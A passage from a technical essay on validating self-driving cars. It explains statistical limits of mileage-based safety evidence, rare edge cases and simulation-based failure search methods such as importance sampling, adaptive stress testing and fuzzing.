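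This greatly reduces the number of scenes needed, and it works well for failures that require only two conditions, such as low sun and a wet road. But the same 210 random scenes would contain only about 81% of the three-way combinations, 29% of the four-way ones and 6.5% of the five-way ones. The Cruise dragging in 2023 required at least four conditions: a pedestrian stranded by oncoming traffic, a neighbouring car that hit her, a body too close to the bumper for the lidar to detect, and a map with a mislabelled lane edge.

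Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives a more ordinary example. A person stands with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If the pole is loose, the person is probably directing traffic at road works, and the car must wait until the person turns the sign to "slow". Any good training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but the right response depends on whether the pole is fixed.

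If the developer's 20 attributes don't include that detail, no selection of scenes will cover it. Hodge and colleagues consider it infeasible to write a comprehensive set of edge cases by hand, even for the specified attributes. The important attributes also differ between systems. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training included no rain or construction zones. A list made for a system trained in a rainy city might have omitted yellow clothing.

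### What a clean record can rule out

Developers could instead let the cars drive and add each rare case when it turns up. A piece of statistics called the rule of three shows how slowly this works. Let an event have probability λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − λ)^n, which is very close to e^(−λn) when λ is small. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean run satisfies:

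e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, and λ is about 3/n

If a fleet drives n miles without meeting a particular event, the 95% upper bound on that event's rate is 3/n per mile, because any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles and never met a lorry carrying a set of traffic lights. Such lorries could still turn up once every 33 million miles, and a fleet that drives 6 million miles a week would then meet one every five or six weeks.

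In this field, the rule is best known from work on deaths. In the first half of 2026, 1.02 people died per 100 million miles on American roads, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half*. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.02 × 10^−8), or about 294 million miles, without a death. In the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) got 275 million miles from the slightly higher rate of 2013. They also calculated the mileage for more demanding goals and less severe outcomes.

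| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than human drivers', with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below human drivers', with an 80% chance of success if it is true | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

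In a mailing-list discussion called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) noted that two pairs of researchers in aerospace, Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, had made this argument almost 25 years before Kalra and Paddock.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars, because a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. Kalra (2016) added in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks. Waymo's cars now drive 6 million miles a week and cover 294 million miles in 49 weeks, but they do so in public service, after the release that the miles were supposed to justify. The 11 billion miles would still take them about 35 years. The 294 million figure also assumes no deaths, and a single death, whoever caused it,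 raises the requirement to about 465 million miles.

*No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* argues that regulators need only decide that a car is unlikely to be much worse than a human driver, which is roughly how they treat teenagers with new licences. This shortens the test, since 147 million miles without a death would rule out a death rate twice that of human drivers. The standard is sensible for deciding whether to let a fleet operate, but it concerns total harm, and a fleet can meet it before most of the rare situations that could cause harm have occurred.

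### Ten kinds of hazard or ten thousand

How much engineers learn from a fleet's miles depends on how many kinds of hazard there are. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) illustrates this with an invented example, given here at a tenth of the original scale. Two fleets each meet one dangerous surprise per million miles. One fleet's surprises come from 10 kinds of situation and the other's from 10,000, and within each fleet all kinds are equally common. Both fleets drive 100 million miles, and engineers then fix every kind they have seen.

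| | 10 kinds | 10,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between events of one particular kind | 10 million miles | 10 billion miles |
| Surprises in 100 million miles | About 100 | About 100 |
| Kinds seen | All 10, about ten times each | About 100, nearly all once |
| Surprises after the fixes | Practically none | One per 1.01 million miles |

In the right-hand column, the engineers have done the same amount of work and every fix worked, but the hazard has fallen by only about 1%. The fleet would have to drive 6.9 billion miles to halve the hazard this way, which would take 22 years at Waymo's present pace.

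Real hazards are presumably a mixture of common and rare kinds. Suppose that ten common kinds account for 90% of the surprises and 10,000 rare kinds for the rest. Fixing the common kinds over the first 100 million miles then makes the cars ten times safer, but the next 100 million miles make hardly any difference. Koopman calls this a testing ceiling, and *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that it could defeat any process of driving, failing and fixing. A company would have an excellent record of improvement until it reached the ceiling, so past progress is weak evidence about the remaining hazards.

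### Estimating what has not turned up yet

The two fleets have the same number of surprises but very different logs, since one is full of repeats and the other has almost none. Alan Turing and I. J. Good used this kind of difference in their wartime codebreaking, and Good published the method in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next event is of a new kind = kinds seen exactly once / total number of events

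This is because any event in the log can be treated as the latest to arrive. That event would have been new if, and only if, its kind appears just once in the log.

Suppose a fleet logs 200 unexpected manoeuvres in 100 million miles, and engineers sort them into 90 kinds, 60 of which have occurred once. The chance that the next manoeuvre is of a new kind is about 60/200, or 30%. At 6 million miles a week, the fleet averages 12 unexpected manoeuvres, so three or four new kinds should appear in the following week. For Koopman's fleets, this estimate is correctly close to zero for the one with 10 kinds and about 99% for the one with 10,000. The estimate is therefore more informative than the event rate, which was the same for both.

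The estimate's accuracy depends on how the engineers sort the events. If they merged the 60 one-off kinds into 20 broader ones with three events each, the estimated chance of something new would drop from 30% to zero without any change to the cars. Logging the 1,593 stoppages of the San Francisco power cut as separate entries would also distort the estimate, reducing it to about 3%, although they had one cause and should count once. The estimate leaves out any kind of mistake that the company's detectors never flag, because such mistakes don't enter the log.

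Another approach borrows the coupon-collector problem, which concerns how many packets a child must buy to complete a set of cards. If there are K equally common kinds, the average number of events needed to see them all is:

K × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/K)

With 100 kinds, it takes 519 events on average to see every kind at least once. Half the kinds appear within about 70 events, but the last one takes another 100 on average. Koopman's 10,000 kinds would take about 98,000 events. At one event per million miles, that is about 98 billion miles of driving, or more than 300 years for Waymo's fleet.

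Developers can estimate how many scenarios they need to record to capture every type. Suppose that there are 100 types of scenario and that even the rarest makes up at least one in 10,000 of those on the road. A random sample of 76,000 scenarios then has at least a 95% chance of including every type. This calculation is useful for ordinary traffic, such as lane changes and left turns, where the types are few and well known. It can't establish whether a collection includes every rare case, because the developer must first supply the number of types and the frequency of the rarest, and nobody knows these for rare cases.

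### Why a rare case is hard to learn

Even with a rare case on file, a neural network may learn little from it. Training proceeds in small steps. The computer takes a batch of examples, works out for each one how the network's internal numbers should change to improve its performance, and applies the average of those changes. This average is an estimate of what mathematicians call the gradient. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, examined what happens when only a tiny share of the examples, ρ, has anything to teach about danger. They proved, under certain assumptions, that:

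variance using all examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using only the dangerous ones

If one example in a million is dangerous, the variance is at least a million times as large, so the network needs about a million times as many examples for an equally reliable step. If the clips were split into batches of 1,000, 999 out of every 1,000 batches would contain no dangerous clip, and the changes they produced would be noise as far as danger is concerned. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because they have fewer dangerous moments to learn from. Liu and Feng note that existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below 1,000 to one, whereas those in safety-critical driving often exceed a million to one.

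The theorem assumes that the changes a network makes after ordinary examples cancel out on average, and that each is as large as the change after a dangerous example. This is plausible at the start of training, when the network's numbers are random, but less so later, because a network that already handles ordinary scenes well needs only small changes from them. Liu and Feng accept that the assumption holds best at the beginning, though they think the problem persists without it. The curse slows learning but doesn't stop it, since Waymo's cars have reached injury crash rates well below those of human drivers.

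Liu and Feng also argue that the shape of the tail is not essential and that rarity itself is the problem. They are right about learning, because a kind of danger that occurs once in 100 million clips is hard to learn even if it is the only one. But the shape matters a great deal to their most direct remedy, which is to train on the rare events alone. In Koopman's example, the fleet with 10 kinds of hazard has about ten recordings of each, while the other fleet has one recording each of about 100 kinds and none of the remaining 9,900. Liu and Feng add in their 2022 preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, that even where recordings exist, crashes alone would not be enough, because the network must also be trained on near misses that the car handled well.

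### Do the rare scenes share a few causes?

Koopman's calculation assumes that each kind of hazard is a separate problem with a separate fix, which may be too pessimistic. The 16 collisions that led to Waymo's recall over chains and gates involved different places and barriers, but one weakness in handling thin obstacles could explain many of them.

Suppose that the 10,000 kinds of rare case come from only 50 underlying weaknesses, each responsible for 200 kinds. Each weakness then appears once in 50 million miles on average, and about 86% of the weaknesses appear at least once in 100 million miles. If fixing a weakness eliminates all 200 of its kinds, fixing those that appeared reduces the hazard by 86% instead of 1%.

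The reduction depends on how many related kinds of event each fix cures. If a fix for one event cures only 20 of the 200 related kinds, the reduction is 18%. What software testers call the pesticide paradox is a reason to expect narrow fixes (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019). When engineers rerun the same tests and repair the software until it passes, they remove the bugs that those tests can find, but bugs that need slightly different conditions remain. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* criticises research that defines corner cases by specific scenarios, such as pedestrians on the road, for not sufficiently exploring how a model will handle examples it has never seen.

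After fixing the software's response to one chain, developers can measure how widely the fix applies by testing it on ropes, cables and half-closed gates that they did not use in the repair. If the software handles those, they have reason to believe that the fix removed an underlying cause. Without such tests, a long list of completed fixes could correspond to any figure from 1% to 86%.

### Caution without a list

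People learn to drive without a list of rare cases. Liu and Feng put a typical learner's training at less than 100 hours, and most drivers get through situations they have never met before. Koopman once saw a person at the side of a road and a dog in the middle of it. He could have driven between them, but something looked odd, so he slowed down. The dog was standing on its hind legs because it was straining against a cable leash he couldn't see. Noticing that something was strange and giving himself time was enough, even without "dog on invisible leash" on a list.

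A self-driving car could slow down, stop or request remote assistance whenever a scene is unfamiliar. This is probably the best reply to the heavy-tail argument, because it works on kinds of hazard that have never occurred. Suppose the car recognises 60% of novel hazards in time and caution prevents harm in 80% of those cases. Harm from novel hazards would fall by 48% immediately, whereas the fleet with 10,000 kinds of hazard would need more than 20 years to achieve the same reduction by finding and fixing them one at a time.

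Koopman thinks robotaxi companies already use this solution, in the form of remote assistants, although they don't like to describe it that way. He names four conditions for it to work. The car must detect when it needs help. The assistant must understand the scene, which may include something the car passed a quarter of a mile earlier, such as a "road closed" sign. There must be enough time, and enough control over the car, to act on the answer. The answer must also be right, because a car that needs help identifying the colour of a traffic light cannot correct a mistaken reply.

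The evidence on the first condition is discouraging. Machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, and in tests by Advani and colleagues, unfamiliarity scores predicted errors poorly. The 60% in the example is therefore an optimistic assumption. Caution can also be the wrong response. Stopping on a railway crossing is dangerous, pulling over injured the woman under the Cruise car, and the cautious response was itself the failure during the San Francisco power cut.

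A car needs some understanding of the scene to choose a safe form of caution. In *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose using language models for this because they have general knowledge that no driving dataset supplies. For example, a system that sees a ball roll into the street could infer that a child may follow, and slow the car. They acknowledge that these models take longer to reason than the milliseconds available for controlling a car, and that this problem is unresolved. The delay matters more when a hazard is too close for the car to slow down first and reason afterwards.

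### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are more common than crashes, so engineers might find dangers sooner by studying them. They can use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a data set. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of measurements. For cars, engineers can record the smallest time margin in each encounter with another road user, study how quickly the counts fall as the margin shrinks, and extend the trend to a margin of zero, where a collision happens.

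Suppose that a fleet records these encounters in 10 million miles:

| Margin | Encounters |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8 seconds | 1,000 |
| Below 0.6 seconds | 100 |
| Below 0.4 seconds | 10 |
| Below 0.2 seconds | 1 |
| Zero (collision) | 0.1, by extrapolation |

The count falls tenfold with each 0.2-second step, so the estimate is one collision per 100 million miles. The rule of three uses only the absence of collisions, so it could establish only that the rate was below one per 3.3 million miles.

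But the estimate is extremely sensitive to the shape of the curve. According to the theory, the amounts by which values pass a sufficiently extreme threshold usually follow a formula called the generalised Pareto distribution. If y is how far the margin falls below 0.8 seconds, then:

share of encounters beyond y = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. The table corresponds to ξ = 0, where the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), with σ about 0.087 seconds. With the same scale, the estimated rate rises to one collision per 15 million miles if ξ = 0.06 and falls to one per 6.6 billion miles if ξ = −0.06. The higher of these rates is more than 400 times the lower, but a thousand near misses would be too few to reliably tell the three curves apart.

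Extrapolation also assumes that collisions are worse versions of the near misses. This is reasonable when a car tends to brake a little late for cyclists, because it will have near misses of varying severity before it hits one. The assumption fails when the car doesn't detect an obstacle at all. A car that doesn't detect a chain across a driveway may enter a hundred open driveways with ample margins and then hit the first chain it encounters. Extrapolation is therefore better at measuring the risk from familiar conflicts than at revealing unfamiliar ones.

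Near misses can still help without any extrapolation. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Koopman, Kane and Black suggest that a company could watch for unusual situations and fix the cause of each near miss before a similar one does harm. In the fleet with 10,000 kinds of dangerous surprise, if each surprise came with ten near misses of the same kind, engineers would learn of about 10% of the kinds in 100 million miles instead of 1%, though most would remain unseen. They also warn that edge cases may occur at the same time, as happened later in the power cut, and a company can't learn from the first stalled car if hundreds stall in the same hour.

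### The list keeps changing

All these calculations treat the set of rare cases as fixed. Adee's doctoral thesis on highly automated driving describes the road as an "open context", meaning a complex environment that keeps changing. New types of vehicle appear, cities redesign junctions, and bridge repairs create detours that no earlier recording contains. Koopman's list of local peculiarities includes Halloween, foot races and the first day of school, so some cases arise only on certain days.

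New kinds of hazard can offset much of the work of fixing old ones. At 6 million miles a week, the fleet with 10,000 kinds of hazard would discover and fix about 300 of them in a year. If changes in traffic added 300 equally common kinds in that year, the total would stay the same. Robotaxis themselves create some of the new hazards. For example, nobody could have recorded a car park full of Waymos reversing towards each other before Waymo had enough cars to fill one.

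The human death rate used for comparison also changes. The American rate was 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021 and 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). To match human drivers, a fleet would have needed about 217 million miles without a death at the 2021 rate, compared with 294 million at the latest rate.

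Software changes faster than traffic, and a new release can create behaviour that earlier versions never showed. In the discussion that Ladkin joined, Koopman (2025) pointed out that every update potentially invalidates previous experience. If every update did, a company that released software weekly could count only the miles driven since the latest release, and 6 million miles without a particular event would show only that it happened less than once in 2 million miles. Discarding all earlier miles is too strict for an update that corrects a few street names on a map, but about right for one that replaces the planner. For the many updates in between, the company has to show which earlier miles still count, and it can't do that from the mileage total.

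## Which search methods find failures before deployment?

Developers cannot list every rare case or wait for a fleet to encounter it, so they also search for failures, mostly in simulation. The driving software controls a simulated car, while the search method sets the traffic, the road and sometimes the sensor errors. A rule called the failure test then determines whether the car failed. The table lists the main methods, roughly from least to most automated.

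| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and catalogues | Experts and accident records | Scenarios to test |
| Random simulation | A simulator, a realistic traffic model and a failure test | A failure rate, with examples if any turn up |
| Importance sampling | The same, plus the probability of each thing the traffic does | A failure rate from far fewer runs |
| Adaptive stress testing | A simulator that it can control step by step, rough probabilities and a failure test | The likeliest failures |
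| Dense reinforcement learning | Recordings of ordinary traffic, a simulator and a failure test | A failure rate and examples |
| Fuzzing | A simulator, starting scenarios and a score for closeness to failure | Examples |
| Language-model agents | A written description of the system and its surroundings, plus a simulator | Examples with descriptions |

A hundred staged crashes may reveal several faults for engineers to fix without showing how often any of them would occur in traffic. Knowing that rate helps a company decide whether to release the car.

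### Hazard analysis and scenario catalogues

Experts can derive tests by analysing what could go wrong, using methods such as STPA. Hodge and colleagues note that STPA can produce very many scenarios, only a small portion of which are edge cases.

The international standard ISO 34502, published in 2022, gives developers a way to group test scenarios by whether the difficulty lies in perceiving the scene, dealing with other traffic or controlling the vehicle. For a car that cuts in, the developer would choose ranges for its speed and distance, then test combinations within them. The standard covers crashes that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, which excludes some impossible tests.

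Crash records are another source of test scenarios. In 2021, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with Waymo's software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. But software that obeys speed limits and red lights will avoid many human crashes without any special skill. Replaying human crashes is also a poor way to find mistakes that only software makes.

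Self-driving cars' own crashes are more relevant for that purpose. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* converts the narratives of 168 Californian crashes into ordered lists of events and compares the lists using methods that biologists use on genomes. The most characteristic pattern was a collision after the self-driving car had stopped. Disengagements appeared in 24% of the sequences and were followed immediately by a collision 68% of the time. A tester can keep the order of events and vary the speeds, gaps and weather. The order preserves more detail than the label "rear-end crash", which doesn't show whether the car had just stopped or the test driver had just taken over.

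A regulator can give every company the same catalogue of test situations and check the results, but the catalogue contains only situations that somebody has experienced or imagined.

### Random simulation

A simulator can also generate traffic at random, with each event as common as it is on the road. If n runs produce k failures, the estimated failure rate is k/n. For a rare failure with probability p per run, the standard error as a share of the true rate is approximately:

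relative error = 1 / √(np)

To estimate a one-in-a-million failure probability with a relative error of 10%, the developer needs enough runs to expect 100 failures, which is 10^8 runs. At ten seconds of computing per run, that would take one computer about 32 years, or 1,000 computers about 12 days. The developer would have to repeat the work for each software version.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues simulated a car that crashed about once in 6 million runs of 400 metres each. They needed 190 million runs to estimate that rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

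Random simulation still has an advantage over more sophisticated methods because it does not depend on a theory of where the failures are. Nearly all its runs simulate ordinary driving, where a fault that makes a car stop for no reason would appear.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered traffic. The developer draws n scenarios from q and calculates:

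estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum over all runs of I(x) × p(x)/q(x)

I(x) is 1 if the car failed and 0 if it did not. The likelihood ratio, p(x)/q(x), weights each failure, so a failure that the altered traffic made 1,000 times as common counts a thousandth as much.

Suppose that a van cuts in sharply in one run in 1,000 and, independently, a cyclist swerves in one run in 1,000. The car crashes only when both happen, so the true rate is one in a million. The developer now makes each event happen in half the runs. Both then happen in a quarter of them, and each crash has the weight:

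(0.001 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.000004

About 75 of 300 runs will end in a crash, so the estimate is 75 × 0.000004 / 300, or one in a million. Its relative error is 10%, the same as for random simulation with 100 million runs.

The correction is accurate only if the traffic model is. If vans cut in and cyclists swerve twice as often on real streets as the model assumes, the true rate is four in a million, and more runs will not reveal the mistake. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) depends on such a model. It surrounds the simulated car with aggressive drivers, then converts the results back using probabilities from a separate model of naturalistic driving.

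A greater danger for unexpected manoeuvres is a fault unrelated to the events the developer made common. Suppose the car also crashes once in a million runs when neither the van nor the cyclist does anything unusual, which raises the true rate to about two in a million. Only about 75 of the 300 runs are of this kind, so the developer will almost certainly miss the fault and report a rate of one in a million with a small margin of error. If the fault does appear, that run has a weight of nearly 4, and the estimate jumps to about one in 75. The method is unbiased, because its estimates would average out to the true rate over endless repetitions, but a developer who runs it once may be badly misled.

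### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way for a system to fail. It treats the search as a sequential decision problem, in which an algorithm chooses what the surroundings do at each moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied the method to an aircraft collision avoidance system. A variant looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. A car developer could use it to find faults that a new software version has introduced.

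Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted the method to a car approaching a crosswalk. At each step, the algorithm chose the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of them. It received this reward:

- 0 if the car hit a pedestrian;
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance from the car to the nearest pedestrian) if the run ended without a collision;
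- −log(1 + M) at every other step.

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the chosen actions depart from the expected ones, relative to their normal variation. A pedestrian who keeps walking as expected adds no penalty. With natural logarithms, a step with an M of 9 adds a penalty of about 2.3. Failing to cause a collision adds at least 10,000, so the algorithm first learns to cause one and then looks for a less unusual way of doing it. Until it causes a collision, the distance term guides the search by penalising near misses less than wide ones.

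The algorithm only needs the simulator to reset the scene, advance it by one step, and report whether the run has ended, so it doesn't need to inspect the driving software. In one scenario, a version using reinforcement learning took about 800,000 simulator steps, while a method that searched a tree of possible actions took 491 million. In an easier scenario, the reinforcement learning version took 800,000 steps and the tree search took 1.85 million.

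The "driving software" here was a simple car-following formula that Koren and colleagues had modified to stop for pedestrians. In one of three scenarios, the search showed that the formula did not respond to pedestrians until they stepped into the road, which left the car too little time to brake. The remedy was to track people beyond the kerb. In the other two scenarios, the pedestrians caused the collision, so the designer had nothing to fix.

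### Crashes that no driver could avoid

An algorithm rewarded for any crash will readily produce ones in which a pedestrian runs into a stationary car. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) tried two changes to the reward in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. One gave extra credit for failures that differed from those already found. They tested it on two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk, counting any approach within half a metre as a failure.

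| Failure | Original reward | With credit for variety |
|---|---|---|
| The leading car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| A pedestrian comes too close to the leading car | 25 | 15 |
| The second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

Variety helped, but 15 of the 25 failures were still the pedestrian's doing.

In a separate experiment, Corso and colleagues counted a collision only if the car had behaved improperly under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe distances and responses. Most of the collisions found without this condition were not the car's fault. In the collisions counted under this condition, the car had usually behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one of these, sensor errors caused the car to keep going when a pedestrian walked out in front of it.

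Such rules depend on assumptions about reaction time and braking. With the settings in this experiment, which allowed no reaction delay, a car at 25 mph needs about 9 metres to stop for a stationary person. A half-second delay would raise the safe distance to about 16 metres and change which crashes count as the car's fault.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that many test methods ignore what the vehicle can physically do. They call the result false rejection. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second that can brake at 7 metres per second squared needs 16 metres to stop. If the simulator places a stationary van 10 metres ahead of it, with no room to swerve, the crash is not evidence of a fault in the software.

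STRIVE, a method published by Rempe and colleagues in 2022, adjusts the surrounding traffic until the tested car crashes, using a learned model of traffic to keep the movements plausible. It then searches for a path that would have avoided the crash. If it finds none, developers can discard the scenario.

This filter is sensible, but it could remove too much. In the Cruise crash in San Francisco, the collision may have been unavoidable, but the car's worst mistake was pulling over afterwards. A search that discarded unavoidable crashes, or stopped every run at impact as Koren's simulator did, would have missed it. Developers should judge the car's response separately from who caused the crash, and let some runs continue after impact.

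### Dense reinforcement learning

In 2023, Feng and colleagues combined importance sampling with reinforcement learning. They trained simulated drivers to follow normal traffic behaviour most of the time and make a dangerous move only at selected moments. Because dangerous moments are rare in the training data, the team deleted uninformative moments and joined the rest together, so that each crash or near crash had a much stronger influence on learning.

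The first test of the method used a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car and received 20 points for each crash. The method discarded 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes. Standard reinforcement learning, which used all the data, made no progress. In one crash, three vehicles boxed the car in.

To estimate a crash rate, they needed traffic that was dangerous but still gave a reliable answer after the correction. They used this reward:

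reward = −I(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × [p(x)/b(x)]

Here q is the traffic behaviour that the network is learning, and b is a fixed behaviour that generates the training runs. A run without a crash earns zero reward. A crash brings a large penalty when it is rare in the learned traffic compared with real traffic, because it would then have a huge weight and could distort the estimate, like the quiet fault in the earlier example. The network therefore learns to make crashes more common while keeping their weights small.

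On a simulated two-lane highway, about one run in 310 ended in a crash, and the method needed 91,000 runs, about 2,100 times fewer than the 190 million needed with random simulation. For 25-kilometre trips, it needed about 940 times fewer. These figures leave out the runs used for training, but the researchers could test a second driving model without retraining the simulated traffic.

The researchers then put a real car, running the open-source driving system Autoware, on two test tracks in Michigan and surrounded it with virtual traffic. The estimates reached the target precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, instead of more than 20 million. The University of Michigan's engineering school said the main benefit was much cheaper testing (Michigan Engineering, 2023).

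The speed-up applies to a limited set of dangers. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather, road works or temporary signs. Their estimate of the crash rate could therefore be very precise and still omit every crash caused by road works, for example.

### Adversarial traffic and failures that exist only in the simulator

Newer simulators learn from recordings how traffic moves and generate new traffic. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *TeraSim* that most of these models cover only about eight seconds or a particular region, and do not produce dangerous events systematically. Their simulator, TeraSim, runs continuously and adds what they call adversities, each with a condition, a behaviour and a probability. For example, if a simulated driver is within 20 metres of a vehicle that is at least 5 metres per second slower, the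 simulator may make the driver hit it. It can also close lanes for road works, and the surrounding traffic adjusts.

In one run, a vehicle cut in front of a car controlled by Autoware, and the car braked to a complete stop. The other vehicle drove away, but the car accelerated so cautiously that the driver behind ran into it. This find is useful because a standard cut-in test would probably have ended with a pass once the car had stopped safely, before the unusually slow restart.

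TeraSim's developers also estimated Autoware's crash rate from about 6,000 runs at one crash per 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate they used for comparison. The estimate is for an open-source planner in simulated traffic and does not measure how Waymo's cars perform. For this experiment, they gave the planner exact information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so the runs could not include perception errors such as a missed chain.

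A simulated failure may also come from the simulator itself. Its tyres may grip too little, or its pedestrians may look so artificial that the camera software misses them. The most direct check is to repeat a sample of the simulated tests on a track. Fremont and colleagues did this in 2020 using Apollo, an open-source driving system, and a pedestrian dummy. In their small set of tests, 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track.

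Those results support using simulation to choose which tests to run on a track. More than a third of the unsafe simulated cases did not recur there, so not every simulated crash should be treated as a defect. Developers can investigate some false leads, but failures that the simulator cannot produce are a worse problem because no track test will follow.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing comes from software testing, where engineers feed a program strange inputs to make it crash. For a self-driving car, the input is a scenario. The fuzzer changes the scenario slightly, runs it, keeps the versions that come closest to a failure and changes those again. This produces examples of failures but doesn't estimate how often they occur, because the fuzzer favours scenarios that seem likely to lead to failure without correcting for how common they are.

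Each fuzzer run is slow, so the order of tests matters. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents Foresee, which ranks moments in a drive by forecast risk and concentrates the search around the riskiest ones. On two research driving systems, Interfuser and Transfuser, Foresee caused more collisions per moment examined than a method that chose moments only by distance to other road users. The distance-based method sometimes found more failures in total, but only by running many more tests.

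Other fuzzers aim at broken traffic laws instead of collisions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, use a language model to turn a written law into a scenario. For a law about giving way at a crosswalk, the model identifies the crosswalk, the pedestrian and the forbidden movement. The fuzzer then scores each run by how much of the space the car could drive into lies within the forbidden area:

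score = area that is both reachable and forbidden / reachable area

It raises this score by adding vehicles that block the car's lawful alternatives, or by repositioning vehicles that prevent the violation. It also shares promising scenarios between similar laws.

Liu and colleagues tested the tool, SLaFE, on version 7.0 of Apollo. It made Apollo break all ten selected Chinese and American laws, taking an average of 5.1 minutes for each. VioHawk, the best earlier tool, found violations of nine. Two older fuzzers, AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz, found none in three hours of computing. Without the sharing between laws, SLaFE found violations of nine and needed about twice as many simulations per law.

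The times make SLaFE look somewhat faster than it was, because it worked on several laws together and its time for each law starts only at the previous success. The experiment used Apollo 7.0, which dates from 2021, so it is better evidence about the fuzzers than about current cars.

### Choosing the failure test

Apollo may have driven badly even in tests where the older fuzzers found few failures. Four of the ten laws concern stopping too close to a crosswalk, traffic light or stop sign, which rarely causes a crash within a short simulation. A search that only checks for collisions would count such runs as passes and discard them. The choice of failure test therefore matters at least as much as the search algorithm for finding unexpected manoeuvres.

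The table shows three simple tests applied to some odd behaviour. The progress test flags a car that stays still when its path is clear, or that is stuck waiting for others.

| Behaviour | Collision test | Traffic-law test | Progress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a stopped school bus with nobody in the road | Missed | Caught, if somebody has encoded the law | Missed |
| Stops at a green light with nobody behind | Missed | Caught only if the rules cover needless stops | Caught |
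| Waits for another robotaxi that is waiting for it | Missed | Probably missed | Caught |
| Honks at other robotaxis in a parking lot | Missed | Missed, unless the rules cover horns | Missed |

*STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests for deadlock, the third row of the table. It counts car A as waiting for car B if A has stopped and its intended path conflicts with B's predicted path in space and time. The cars are in deadlock if B is also waiting for A, or for a third car that is waiting for A. The search adjusts routes and starting times so that several cars reach the same spot together. On two research driving systems, it produced an average of 188 deadlocks, compared with 59 for the best alternative. The test is relevant to robotaxi fleets, whose cars have blocked one another on real streets.

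*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) also looks beyond crashes. It tests four open-source driving systems in situations such as merging and crossing a junction, with other vehicles at varying distances. The car should go only when the gap is large enough, and most problems appeared near the point where it should switch from waiting to going. At traffic lights, Apollo sometimes went when it was unsafe and sometimes failed to go at all. At a yield sign, a system called LGSVL repeatedly behaved oddly, entering the conflict area and waiting there for the approaching vehicle.

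Stricter tests can produce false alarms. A car that stops on a crosswalk because the traffic ahead has stopped may have a lawful excuse, and a car that waits at a green light may be giving way to an ambulance. One check, from *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline* (discussed below), is to compare the automatic verdicts with human ones. Developers can also combine many measures of driving quality. Tang and colleagues describe work by Jahangirova and others that uses 26 together.

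A list of rules won't cover a behaviour that nobody has thought to forbid. A developer could instead use a measure of surprise, such as the one Waymo's researchers applied to other vehicles, to search for runs in which the car departs most from what other drivers would expect. This could find strange manoeuvres that nobody had described beforehand, but it would also flag sensible emergency braking, so people would still have to review the results.

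### Scenarios written by language models

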